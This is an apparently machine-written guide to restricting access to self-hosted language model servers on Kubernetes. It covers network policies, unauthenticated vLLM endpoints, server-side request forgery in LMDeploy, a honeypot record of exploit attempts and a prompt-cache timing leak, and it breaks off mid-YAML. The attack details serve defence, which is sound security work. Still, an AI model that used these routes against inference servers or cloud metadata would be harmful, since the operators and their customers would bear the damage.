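# Restricting access to language model servers on Kubernetes: network policies, pod security standards, RBAC and secrets

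## How a model server runs in a Kubernetes cluster and what is open by default

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across a group of machines. Users package each program in a container with the files it needs. Kubernetes then picks a machine, starts the container on it, restarts the container when it fails and connects it to the others. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) calls Kubernetes the de facto standard for this work. Organisations that host their own language models often run them on Kubernetes inside an inference server, a program that loads a model's weights and answers requests over the network. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server.

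Programs in Kubernetes share a flat network, so each can reach all the others, whichever machine they run on. This makes it easier to move older applications into the cloud, but it also leaves an inference server open by default to everything else in the cluster and lets it connect to nearly everything. Kubernetes has four mechanisms for restricting access: network policies, pod security admission, role-based access control (RBAC) and the handling of Secrets.

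### An example cluster

An example cluster has 10 nodes, which are physical or virtual machines, and runs 200 pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs and consists of one or more containers that share a network address. One pod runs vLLM, which listens for requests on port 8000. Two run a gateway, a proxy that authenticates callers and forwards only permitted requests to vLLM. One runs Prometheus, a monitoring program that collects measurements from other pods at short intervals. Most of the remaining 196 are client applications, such as a support chatbot or a tool that summarises contracts.

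The administrators have sorted the pods into namespaces, which are named divisions of a cluster to which permissions and policies attach. vLLM is in "llm", the gateway pods are in "gateway", the client applications are in "apps" and Prometheus is in "monitoring". Namespaces alone do not restrict traffic between pods, so a pod in "apps" can connect to a pod in "llm" as easily as to another pod in "apps".

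Pods are often replaced, and a replacement usually has a new address. A Service gives callers one stable name and address for a set of pods, which it selects by their labels (short key-value tags). For example, a Service named "vllm" might select the pods in the "llm" namespace that carry the label "app: vllm". A network plugin, which is separate from Kubernetes, gives each pod its address and carries traffic between nodes. Kubernetes also relies on the plugin to enforce network policies, so if the plugin lacks that feature, the cluster will accept a policy but never apply it.

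The remaining parts are used to manage the cluster. The API server receives every request to change something in the cluster and allows or rejects it. On each node, an agent called the kubelet starts and supervises the pods. Each pod also has a service account, the identity it uses when it sends requests to the API server.

### Calling the model

When a customer types a question into the support chatbot, the chatbot's pod looks up the address of the gateway's Service by name in the cluster's internal directory. It sends its request to that address, along with an API key that identifies the chatbot. Software on the chatbot's node replaces the Service's address with that of one of the two gateway pods, and the network plugin delivers the packets. The gateway checks the key and confirms that the chatbot may use the requested model. It then opens a second connection, to the "vllm" Service on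 port 8000. vLLM converts the text into tokens, runs the model on the node's GPU and streams the answer back through the gateway.

The API server and RBAC are not involved in this exchange unless someone adds a proxy that checks permissions with the API server. Only the gateway checks the caller, and the chatbot can bypass it by connecting directly to the "vllm" Service. Any pod can look up that Service's name and address, and vLLM will answer any pod that connects unless its operator has set a key on vLLM itself. Until a network policy blocks this direct route, the gateway restricts only the applications that send their requests through it.

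Bufalino and colleagues found a damaging example of the same problem in Concourse, a system that builds and tests software. Its central pod opens ports that carry commands to worker pods. Only programs inside the central pod should be able to use those ports, but the default network let every pod in the cluster reach them, so the researchers could start containers of their choosing and edit running jobs. An open port is reachable even if the pod's specification doesn't mention it.

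### Changing the object that runs the model

The second path begins when an engineer wants to install a newer version of vLLM. She edits a manifest, a text file that describes the state she wants: the container image, one copy, one GPU, port 8000 and the namespace "llm". The manifest defines a Deployment, which keeps a set number of identical pods running. She then runs "kubectl apply" on the file.

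1. The command-line tool kubectl sends the manifest to the API server, which establishes who she is.
2. The API server consults the RBAC rules: may this person change Deployments in "llm"?
3. Admission controllers, which are plugins inside or beside the API server, inspect the request and can reject or alter it. If they let it through, the API server stores the new Deployment. No new pod exists yet.
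4. A controller, a program that compares what the cluster has with what it should have, finds that a pod is missing. It sends the API server its own request to create one, under its own identity, and this request goes through authentication, authorization and admission in turn.
5. The scheduler, another part of the cluster's management, picks a node with a free GPU.
6. The kubelet on that node fetches the image, has the network plugin connect the pod, mounts the credentials that the pod's specification names and starts vLLM. Once the pod reports that it is ready, the "vllm" Service begins to send it requests.

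Pod security admission can reject the pod only at the fourth step, because its enforcing mode applies to pods and not to the objects that create them, according to the *Security* section of the Kubernetes documentation. The engineer's command can therefore succeed even though no pod is ever created. The other two modes, which issue warnings and write to the audit log, do apply to the Deployment, so she would see a warning if an administrator had turned on the warning mode.

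These two paths require different permissions, so restricting one does not restrict the other. The chatbot can send requests to the model without any rights over Kubernetes objects, and the engineer can replace the model or the program that serves it without a key to the gateway.

Access to the Kubernetes API and access to the model server are connected through pod labels and service accounts. A Service sends traffic to any ready pod in its namespace that has the right label, so someone allowed to create pods in "llm" can create one with that label and receive a share of the customers' questions. Bufalino and colleagues describe a related fault in Thanos, which stores Prometheus data for the long term. Two different components had the same label, and an attacker inside either one could have impersonated the service. Service accounts create a risk in the other direction, because an attacker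 who takes control of vLLM through the requests it answers may find a credential for the API server in its pod.

### What is open before anyone restricts it

In the example cluster as first installed, all 199 other pods can connect to port 8000 on the vLLM pod, but 196 of them have no reason to. The exceptions are the two gateway pods and Prometheus, which collects vLLM's metrics from the same port. The default network lets every pod in the cluster connect to every other, so the 200 pods form 200 × 199 = 39,800 permitted pairs of caller and target.

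By default, vLLM can also open outbound connections to any other pod, the API server and the internet, unless a firewall outside Kubernetes blocks them. In a cloud, it can usually also reach the provider's metadata service at a local address (normally 169.254.169.254), where a machine can obtain credentials for the cloud account.

If nobody assigns a service account to a pod, Kubernetes assigns the one named "default" in the pod's namespace. It also mounts a token for that account, which programs in the pod can present to the API server. Since version 1.22, this token has been short-lived and renewed automatically. With RBAC on, the default account can do little more than list the kinds of object the API server offers, so the token is harmless at first. It becomes dangerous when an administrator grants the default account more rights to make some other program work, because every pod in the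 namespace that uses the account gets those rights too. vLLM in its ordinary role doesn't need the token, and one line in the pod's specification stops Kubernetes from mounting it.

Finally, Kubernetes does not by default limit the access that a pod in "llm" can be given to its node. Kubernetes defines three levels of restriction, privileged, baseline and restricted, and an administrator selects one by labeling the namespace. A namespace without the label gets the privileged level, which restricts nothing, unless the administrators have set a stricter default for the whole cluster. At the privileged level, a pod in "llm" could be configured to share its node's network or mount the node's files.

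Each of the four mechanisms addresses a different part of this, at a different moment:

- A NetworkPolicy lists which connections may enter or leave selected pods, and the network plugin applies it when a pod tries to connect.
- Pod Security Admission decides whether a pod's specification asks for more than its namespace's level permits, and acts when a person or a controller creates the pod.
- RBAC decides which identity may perform which action on which Kubernetes object, at every request to the API server.
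- A Secret holds credentials for the pods whose specifications name it, and the kubelet delivers them when it starts those pods.

These controls take effect at different times, which matters when tightening a cluster that is already in use. If an administrator labels the "llm" namespace as restricted, a vLLM pod already running there keeps running, because the check happens when a pod is created. If she removes a role from a service account, the change applies to the account's next request to the API server. A password that a pod has already read stays in that pod's memory, even if the Secret is later changed or deleted.

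### How common exposure is

Most published figures count servers that respond to requests from the public internet or mistakes in configuration files, which are related to what is open by default in a cluster but don't measure it directly.

The largest count concerns Ollama, a program for running language models that comes without authentication. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, probed Ollama's default port on every IPv4 address once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. On the first day 10,473 addresses gave a valid Ollama response, and on the last day 16,059 did. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses responded at least once. Turnover was high, with 26.4% of these addresses appearing on only one day and about a tenth appearing on 90 days or more.

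Intruder, a company that sells detection of exposed systems, described a smaller scan in a May 2026 article for The Hacker News. It found hosts through certificate transparency logs, which are public registers of the certificates that servers use for encrypted connections. It then sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% of them, roughly 1,600, answered without requiring any authentication. The other 69% may have required a password or may only have been overloaded.

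Intruder's sample also over-represents hosts that have certificates. Xu and colleagues tried an encrypted connection to the standard web port of every address they had recorded, and only 14.44% completed it. They tried once, after the year was over, when many of the addresses had presumably stopped responding, so the share among live servers was probably higher. Even so, a search that starts from certificates is likely to miss many servers.

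Neither scan reveals much about vLLM on Kubernetes. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their figures to vLLM, which differs in deployment and authentication, and they could not observe servers behind firewalls or authenticated proxies. The "vllm" Service in the example cluster has only an internal address, so a scan from the internet would not find it, but 199 pods could still connect to it.

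NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use, workload and errors over HTTP, typically on port 9400, for a program like Prometheus to collect. Lava, another security company, ran four scans between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers offering this data to the internet without requiring authentication, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and exposed data on over 12,000 distinct GPUs. Anyone could see each GPU's exact model and how hard it was working.

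About a quarter of those servers also exposed profiling endpoints, which developers use to study a program's performance. Enough simultaneous requests to these endpoints could exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. The load could also slow other work on the same machine, including inference. Lava's researchers found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official container, after first blaming careless operators. The vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), gives the flaw a severity of 8.2 out of 10. Version 4.8.2 of the exporter fixes it, and current versions leave profiling off unless an operator enables it.

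Because the cluster network is flat, every pod can reach port 9400, just as it can reach port 8000. If the example cluster ran DCGM Exporter, a compromised chatbot in "apps" could have crashed the monitoring even if the port was not reachable from the internet. A NetworkPolicy that admits only the Prometheus pod would have prevented this, unless the exporter used its node's own network, where such policies do not apply.

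Lava's sample is a weak measure of inference clusters, because a machine that publishes GPU data may be training a model, serving one or sitting idle, and Help Net Security's account does not separate Kubernetes nodes from other servers. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that nearly 60% of the GPUs showed zero utilisation when Lava looked, and that Lava does not consider this snapshot representative of the AI industry. The scans do show that hundreds of machines ran a vendor's container with its unsafe default unchanged.

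In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) collected 10,000 valid Kubernetes manifests from public GitHub repositories, 1,000 for each year from 2015 to 2024, and checked them with three tools. They found 14,375 distinct misconfigurations, of which the tools rated 60.19% as low in severity, 38.27% as medium and 1.54%, or about 220, as high. (One sentence in the paper gives the severe share as nearly a quarter, which contradicts the paper's own percentages.) Service accounts and RBAC objects had the worst ratings, with more than half of their misconfigurations rated medium or high.

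The same paper compares early and stable versions of 73 applications in the official repository of Helm, a tool that packages Kubernetes applications for reuse. By the stable release, developers had corrected 72 of the 336 faults in the early versions. They fixed 55% of the faults in resource limits and health checks, but only 16.28% of those in access and privileges. One would expect roughly this gap, because a missing health check causes trouble that its owner notices, whereas an excessive permission can remain for years without breaking anything.

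A manifest on GitHub may not show how a running cluster is configured, though. It may be a classroom exercise, or its author may have abandoned it. Even a faultless manifest can run in a cluster that has no network policies. Most of the files in the sample also predate vLLM, which appeared in 2023.

Bufalino and colleagues deployed 287 open-source applications from six organisations in a Kubernetes cluster and found 634 network misconfigurations, an average of 2.2 per application. They assumed an attacker who controls one container and has no special privileges, as would someone who has broken into a client application in "apps". They tested the applications as their publishers package them, before an administrator adds restrictions, and gave no separate rate for inference servers.

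*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a poorly isolated Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers, including a company selling access to open models. It was one of 32 clusters that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined at 25 GPU cloud providers between April and July 2026. The provider had not correctly enforced a default-deny network policy, which blocks every connection that is not expressly allowed, and the kubelets answered on public addresses. Using a second account of their own as the target, the testers showed that one customer could run code in another's part of the cluster. An attacker who did this to the model company could have read its users' prompts and might have altered the answers. The provider took months to fix the problems, mainly by upgrading the software meant to keep customers apart. This was a single cluster with several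 faults at once, and the paper gives no rate for any of them.

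## vLLM: limiting which pods can connect to the model server

vLLM has an access control of its own. If an operator starts it with the option "--api-key", callers must present that key to use /v1/chat/completions, the path to which most chat applications send their questions. On vLLM's *Security* page, the maintainers warn operators not to rely on the key alone, because the server checks it only on paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. Port 8000 also answers many other paths, and on those vLLM asks for no credentials at all.

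### Paths that answer without a key

| Path | Effect | Present | Key needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| /v1/chat/completions | Answers a conversation | By default | Yes |
| /v1/load_lora_adapter | Loads extra weights that can change the model's behaviour | If the operator enables run-time loading | Yes |
| /invocations | Runs the same inference as the /v1 paths | By default | No |
| /health, /version, /metrics | Report the server's state | By default | No |
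| /pause | Stops the model from generating | In development mode | No |
| /update_weights | Loads new weights into the running model | In development mode | No |
| /collective_rpc | Runs arbitrary methods inside the engine | In development mode | No |

If an attacker takes over the support chatbot's pod but has no key for vLLM, a question sent to /v1/chat/completions returns an error, but the same question sent to /invocations returns an answer. vLLM offers the second path for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker hosting service, and it leads to the same inference functions. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6920* records this gap as a vulnerability in the company's own inference server. Red Hat rated it Moderate because it exposes inference without directly harming the system's integrity or availability. That rating seems a little low, since any pod in the cluster could keep an expensive GPU busy.

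The paths /pause and /update_weights can do more damage. By default, /pause aborts the requests in progress, and vLLM then rejects new ones until someone calls /resume. Both paths exist for reinforcement learning, where a training program repeatedly replaces the weights of the model that generates its examples. vLLM's documentation is inconsistent about when they are present. The *Security* page lists them for any server that generates text, but vLLM's source code adds them only if the operator has set the variable VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE to 1. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* guide gives the same condition for /pause, and vLLM (2026) gives it for the weight transfer paths. A current server started with default settings should therefore have neither. An operator can check by requesting /is_paused, which changes nothing and returns a "not found" error when these paths are absent.

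From version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, a caller could also reach the /v1 paths without a key. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), the key check read the path from an address that the web framework had rebuilt partly from text supplied by the caller, but the framework used the path actually requested to choose which function to run. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.1 out of 10.

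According to the advisory, the flaw did not affect servers behind nginx or another proxy that follows web standards. In the example cluster, though, the compromised chatbot could bypass the gateway until a network policy blocked direct connections to the model server.

### How network policies work

A NetworkPolicy belongs to one namespace and applies only to pods in that namespace. To work out whether the chatbot in "apps" can connect to vLLM in "llm", an administrator can go through four steps, which follow the rules in Kubernetes' *Network Policies*:

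1. Find the policies that select the vLLM pod. Each policy has a field called podSelector, which picks pods by their labels. An empty podSelector picks every pod in the namespace. If no policy selects vLLM, every pod can connect to it.
2. See whether any of these policies covers ingress, meaning connections into the pod. A field called policyTypes lists the directions a policy covers. A single policy that selects vLLM and covers ingress isolates it in that direction, so that other pods can connect only if a rule allows them. Connections out of vLLM stay unrestricted until some policy covers egress.
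3. Look for a rule that allows the chatbot. Kubernetes adds together the rules of all the policies that apply, so one matching rule in one policy is enough, and the order of the policies makes no difference.
4. Check the chatbot's end. If a policy covers egress from the chatbot, one of its rules must allow the connection too. Both ends have to permit a connection, but replies need no rule of their own.

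Kubernetes network policies have no deny rules, so adding a policy can't block connections that another policy allows. If a colleague once created a policy in "llm" that allows all ingress, perhaps while debugging an outage, stricter policies added later will have no effect on incoming connections until somebody finds the permissive one and deletes it.

Administrators usually start with a policy that isolates the whole namespace:

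```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-ingress
  namespace: llm
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
```

This policy selects every pod in "llm", covers ingress and contains no rules, so it allows no incoming traffic. It is easy to reverse by accident, because one empty rule in the "ingress" field, written "- {}", allows all incoming traffic.

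The second policy lets the gateway pods in:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-gateway
  namespace: llm
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: vllm
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
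    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

The first podSelector selects the pods that the policy protects, and the one under "from" selects the allowed callers. The rule also needs the namespaceSelector because a podSelector on its own under "from" matches only pods in the policy's own namespace, "llm", which has no gateway pods. A policy cannot refer to a namespace by name, so the namespaceSelector uses the label "kubernetes.io/metadata.name". Kubernetes sets this label on every namespace, with the namespace's name as its value, and nobody can change it.

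The policy must name the port the pod listens on, which may differ from the Service's port. In the GPU example in vLLM's *Using Kubernetes*, the Service takes requests on port 80 and passes them to port 8000 on the pod, so a policy that allowed only port 80 would block the gateway. Because the rule names only port 8000, it also blocks other pods from reaching any additional port that vLLM opens, such as its optional gRPC interface, which has no authentication, or the internal ports it uses to coordinate several machines.

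The default-deny policy protects the other pods in "llm", including any added later. It adds nothing to the protection of the vLLM pod while "allow-gateway" is in place, since that policy already isolates the pod, but it would keep the pod isolated if somebody deleted "allow-gateway". *Network Policy*, a tutorial from Kubermatic, which sells a Kubernetes platform, protects LocalAI, another language model server, in nearly the same way. However, its default-deny policy selects only pods with LocalAI's label, so any other pod in that namespace stays open.

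### One dash too many

In the policy above, a single dash introduces both the namespaceSelector and the podSelector under "from". They form one entry, and a caller has to match both. Here is the same fragment with one more dash:

```yaml
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
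```

These are now two entries, and a caller has to match only one. The rule admits every pod in the "gateway" namespace, whatever its labels, and every pod in "llm" labelled "app: gateway". Kubernetes accepts both versions without a warning because both are valid.

In the example cluster, the mistake would have no effect at first, because the "gateway" namespace contains only the two gateway pods. If somebody later started a debugging pod or a log collector there, it would also be able to connect to vLLM. If an administrator used the same pattern to let a single contract summariser in "apps" call vLLM directly, the extra dash would immediately admit every client application in the cluster. The command "kubectl describe networkpolicy" prints the rule as Kubernetes parsed it, which is easier to check than the indentation.

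### Who can connect before and after

Before the policies were applied, all 199 other pods could connect to vLLM. The default-deny policy alone would block them all, and customers would no longer get responses from the model. The "allow-gateway" policy admits the two gateway pods, and a similar rule for Prometheus would admit a third pod. The node that vLLM runs on can still connect under any of these policies.

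If the policies admit Prometheus, they remove 196 of the cluster's 39,800 permitted pairs of caller and target, or about half a percent. These were the pairs that let a compromised application use the model without going through the gateway. The chatbot can still connect to every other application, and vLLM can still connect to everything it could before.

### What the policy does not cover

"kubectl get networkpolicy" lists policies even if the network plugin cannot enforce them. A plugin that can enforce them still needs a moment to process a new policy, and the Kubernetes API does not show when it has finished. A pod that starts before then may briefly run unprotected. Once the plugin has processed the policy, it must isolate each new pod before any of the pod's containers start.

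According to Kubernetes' documentation, whether a new policy closes connections that are already open depends on the network plugin. If the chatbot had a long-lived direct connection to vLLM when the administrator applied the policies, that connection might stay open. Restarting the vLLM pod afterwards closes any such connection, but the model then takes a few minutes to load again.

The exemption for the pod's own node lets the kubelet check the server's health. In vLLM's GPU example, the kubelet requests /health on port 8000 every 5 seconds to check readiness and every 10 seconds to check liveness. If a strict policy could block these requests, the kubelet would repeatedly restart a healthy server. The exemption doesn't cover ordinary pods on the same node, because they have their own addresses. However, an attacker who escapes from one of their containers onto the node can reach port 8000.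 In a cluster with 200 pods on 10 nodes, about 19 other pods share vLLM's node on average. Reserving GPU nodes for model servers lowers that number.

Traffic can also arrive from the node in less obvious ways. Anyone allowed to forward ports through the API server can reach vLLM through the kubelet on its node, so RBAC has to limit who has that permission. If the "vllm" Service has an address that can be reached from outside the cluster, Kubernetes may replace the caller's address with a node's before the network plugin applies the policy. If that node is the one running vLLM, the policy may let outside callers in.

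Pods on the host network, which share their node's address instead of having their own, are harder still. Kubernetes leaves the effect of a NetworkPolicy on them undefined, and most plugins treat their traffic as the node's. In vLLM's guide, the manifest for AMD GPUs sets "hostNetwork: true", while the one for NVIDIA GPUs doesn't. An operator who copied the AMD manifest into "llm" could apply both policies, see them listed, and still have a server that any pod in the cluster can call. If the gateway pods ran on the host network, most plugins would not recognise them by their labels and would block them unless they shared vLLM's node.

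Labels are a weak form of identification. The plugin admits a caller because it runs in "gateway" with the label "app: gateway", and does not check what program the pod runs. Anyone who can create a pod in that namespace, directly or through a Deployment, can add the label and connect. An attacker who takes over a real gateway pod can also connect, and anyone who can edit NetworkPolicies in "llm" can add a rule that admits another caller. An administrator who relies on these policies should review who holds these rights in both namespaces. Verifying a caller's identity requires a separate mechanism based on service accounts.

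### Prometheus and the shared port

A NetworkPolicy filters traffic by address, protocol and port number, so it cannot distinguish one web path from another. vLLM's *Production Metrics* explains that vLLM publishes its measurements at /metrics on the same server that answers inference requests. A rule that lets Prometheus read /metrics on port 8000 therefore also lets it send prompts to /invocations, and neither path requires a key. An attacker who broke into the monitoring system could use the model freely and, if the server ran in development mode, could also pause it or change its weights.

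One remedy is to run a small proxy as a second container in the vLLM pod. The proxy listens on another port, say 8001, and forwards only requests for /metrics. The network policy then lets Prometheus connect to port 8001 and the gateway to port 8000. This works with any network plugin that enforces policies. It also works with several copies of vLLM, because Prometheus can read each copy's metrics separately.

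Some plugins offer a more direct solution. Kubermatic notes that Cilium's own policy type, CiliumNetworkPolicy, can filter web requests as well as ports. Such a policy could allow Prometheus to read /metrics and nothing else. Clusters with a different plugin cannot use it, so administrators would have to rewrite the rule if they changed plugins.

### Allowing only certain paths at the gateway

The gateway needs port 8000 for its work, so a network policy cannot stop it from passing on a request for /invocations. It has to filter paths itself. vLLM's maintainers call a proxy that forwards an explicit list of paths and blocks all others the most effective approach, and they name nginx, Envoy and Kubernetes Gateway as options. In nginx the path rules could look like this, leaving aside the lines that check the caller's key:

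```nginx
server {
  listen 8080;

  location = /v1/chat/completions {
    proxy_pass http://vllm.llm.svc.cluster.local:8000/v1/chat/completions;
  }
  location = /v1/models {
    proxy_pass http://vllm.llm.svc.cluster.local:8000/v1/models;
  }
  location / {
    return 404;
  }
}
```

The equals signs make nginx match the whole path. A rule that forwarded everything under /v1/ would also forward /v1/load_lora_adapter on a server that allows adapters to be loaded at run time. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, and a customer who could load one could change how the model behaves for everybody else. A list of permitted paths is also safer than a list of forbidden ones because new versions of vLLM add paths, plugins can add more, and nginx will refuse these until somebody permits them.

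The gateway can also inspect request parameters. The parameter "n" sets how many answers vLLM generates for one prompt, and its default limit is 16,384. A single request near that limit could exhaust the machine's memory. The maintainers suggest a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers, which the operator can set in vLLM itself, and they recommend further checks and rate limits at the proxy.

A network policy can't protect customers who share one vLLM server from each other, because all their requests arrive from the same two pods. When two prompts begin with the same words, vLLM reuses its work on the first and starts answering the second sooner. A customer can therefore guess the beginning of someone else's prompt and learn from the delay whether the guess was right. The *Security* page refers to research that distinguished the two cases almost perfectly with a shared beginning of only 8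 tokens. To prevent this leak, the gateway can add a secret random value, different for each customer, to every request in the `cache_salt` field. It must overwrite any value the customer sent. vLLM then reuses work only between requests with the same value, so the server loses some speed.

The ingress policy on "llm" stops callers from bypassing this path list, but it doesn't redirect them to the gateway. An application that was calling the "vllm" Service directly will stop working until its owner gives it the gateway's address and a key.

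### Testing the policy and the gateway

Administrators can avoid such surprises by finding out what connects directly to the model server before they enforce a policy. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud provider, recommends that customers whose clusters use Cilium start in its audit mode, which logs the connections a policy would block but still allows them. In the example cluster, a day or two of these logs would show connections from any application that bypasses the gateway, and from Prometheus if nobody had written a rule for it.

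After that, the administrator needs one connection that should succeed and one that should fail. A successful connection alone would look the same with no policy at all, while a failed one might only mean that vLLM was still loading or that somebody had misspelt the Service's name. Kubermatic's tutorial runs its tests before applying the policies as well, when every one of them should succeed. This command starts a temporary pod in "apps" and tries to reach vLLM from it:

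```
kubectl run policy-test -n apps --image=busybox --rm -i --restart=Never -- \
  wget -T 5 -q -O - http://vllm.llm.svc.cluster.local:8000/version
```

Before the policies are applied, the command should print vLLM's version number. Afterwards, it should time out after 5 seconds. The command requests /version because that path needs no API key. A request to /v1/models could return an "unauthorized" error, which is easy to mistake for a block even though it shows that the connection reached vLLM. Ping is not a useful test because it uses ICMP, and Kubernetes does not define how network policies affect ICMP. A ping may therefore succeed when port 8000 is closed or fail when the port is open.

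Six requests cover both the policy and the path list:

| Caller | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway pod | vLLM, /version | Version number |
| A test pod in "apps" | vLLM, /version | Timeout |
| A test pod in "gateway" without the label "app: gateway" | vLLM, /version | Timeout |
| A test pod in "llm" with the label "app: gateway" | vLLM, /version | Timeout |
| The chatbot, with its key | Gateway, /v1/chat/completions | An answer from the model |
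| The chatbot, with its key | Gateway, /invocations | Error 404 from the gateway |

The third and fourth requests test for the extra dash, which the first two would not reveal. If either the third or the fourth returns a version number, the rule is accepting callers that match only one of its two conditions. A version number in the second row suggests a larger fault, such as a plugin that doesn't enforce policies, a vLLM pod on the host network or a forgotten policy that allows all traffic.

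These tests are worth repeating on a schedule and after every change of network plugin, because NetworkPolicy has no logging of its own and a policy that stops working causes no errors. Nanos and colleagues found a GPU cloud provider that had not correctly enforced its default-deny policy. Regularly testing a connection that should be blocked could have revealed the fault.

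## LMDeploy: limiting what the model server can reach

The gateway in the example cluster checks who is calling and which path they request, but it does not check the addresses inside a permitted request. Some model servers fetch those addresses themselves, so a caller can use the server to access addresses the caller cannot reach directly. LMDeploy, an open-source inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a vulnerability of this kind, CVE-2026-33626, until version 0.12.3.

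Users often send a picture to a model as a web address, and the server downloads the picture and passes it to the model. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy would download from any address that began with "http", including addresses on the internal network. This allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, so that the request comes from inside the network. The model server can usually connect to databases in the cluster and to the cloud's metadata service, which someone on the internet cannot reach directly.

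OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which credits Igor Stepansky of Orca Security with the discovery. LMDeploy did not validate addresses and had no list of forbidden internal ranges. By default, it listened on every network interface and required no API key. Requiring a key would have kept strangers out, but any customer with one could still have sent the request.

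The advisory warns that an attacker could obtain cloud credentials this way, but its published test shows only that LMDeploy's loading function connects to an address on its own machine. The loader would presumably fail to decode credentials as an image, and how much the caller learns would then depend on the error message. Even an error message with no details can reveal whether a port is open.

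### The first recorded attempt

Sysdig, which sells security monitoring, ran a vulnerable LMDeploy server as a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the first attempt came at 03:35 UTC on April 22, 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory in its main database. The advisory had been on the project's own page since April 18, about three and a half days before the attempt. Sysdig counts from the database publication because project-level advisories are hard to search.

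Sysdig also stresses that nobody had published exploit code, but the attacker had little to work out because the advisory contained a sample request. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33626*, the official record, already had the label "poc" (proof of concept) nearly ten hours before the attempt.

The attacker sent 10 requests in about eight and a half minutes. Six of them gave LMDeploy an image address to fetch:

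- One pointed to the path on AWS's metadata service that hands out credentials.
- Four pointed to ports on the server's own machine, where the Redis and MySQL databases and web servers usually listen.
- One pointed to a public callback service, which would have told the attacker that the server could reach the internet.

The other four requests went to LMDeploy's own paths. One tried to disconnect two engines in an installation spread over several machines, an operation that required no authentication by default. A gateway with a list of permitted paths would have refused three of the four and forwarded only an ordinary chat request. It would also have forwarded all six image requests, because they used the same path as any other question to the model.

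A honeypot has no customers or real credentials, so this episode shows an attacker's interest but no damage. It was also only one session from one address, but it does suggest that monthly patching is too slow for a server that strangers can reach.

### Checks inside the server

Version 0.12.3 of LMDeploy rejects internal addresses but checks only the address in the request. If a public website answers with a redirect to an internal address, LMDeploy follows it. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) lists every version through 0.14.0 as affected, so operators who installed the April fix were still exposed.

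OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* confirms the flaw on version 0.14.0 and gives the dates. George Chen reported it on June 12, received no reply and published it on July 18. The maintainers merged a fix two days later. OSV's record, last modified on August 12, names the commit that contains the fix but no release that includes it, so operators need to check that their version has the commit.

vLLM has had similar trouble: Vulners' *CVE-2026-25960 SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* describes a way around an earlier fix, caused by two parts of the program reading the same address differently.

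It is safer to list the sites a server may use than the addresses it must avoid. vLLM has an option for this, "--allowed-media-domains", and vLLM's *Security* page recommends turning off redirects as well. If the company in the example keeps its customers' photos at images.example.com, the container's settings would include:

```yaml
args:
- --allowed-media-domains
- images.example.com
env:
- name: VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS
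  value: "0"
```

The list also covers the file addresses in batch transcription and translation jobs. It should leave out sites where anyone can publish files, since an attacker could use them to serve very large or very slow downloads. vLLM limits a single download to 256 MB by default.

An application can also send the image itself in the request, so the server doesn't have to download it. If applications do this, the gateway can remove web addresses from image fields, as Sysdig suggests for operators who cannot upgrade.

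These settings protect only the part of vLLM that downloads media. If an attacker finds a flaw that lets them run code in the server, that code can bypass the list when it opens connections, but an egress policy still applies because it covers everything in the pod.

### An egress policy for the model server

The first policy blocks all outbound connections from the "llm" namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
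kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-egress
  namespace: llm
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

vLLM can still answer the gateway and Prometheus, because replies need no rule. Most of what a model server needs works without outbound connections from its pod:

| Need | Who opens the connection | Egress rule for the vLLM pod |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from customers | The gateway | None |
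| Metrics | Prometheus | None |
| Health checks | The kubelet | None |
| The container image | The node | None |
| Files on a mounted network volume | Usually the node | None |
| Looking up a name | vLLM | DNS |
| Downloading weights | vLLM | The model's source |
| Downloading customers' images | vLLM | The image store |

A pod that downloads its weights needs DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. Kubernetes warns that a policy denying all egress blocks DNS too. This second policy permits lookups, using the labels that the cluster's DNS pods usually carry:

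```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-dns
  namespace: llm
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: vllm
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
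      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
```

The download itself needs a third policy. Large model repositories deliver files from many addresses that change without notice, so a standard NetworkPolicy has to allow the whole internet and leave out the internal ranges:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-weight-download
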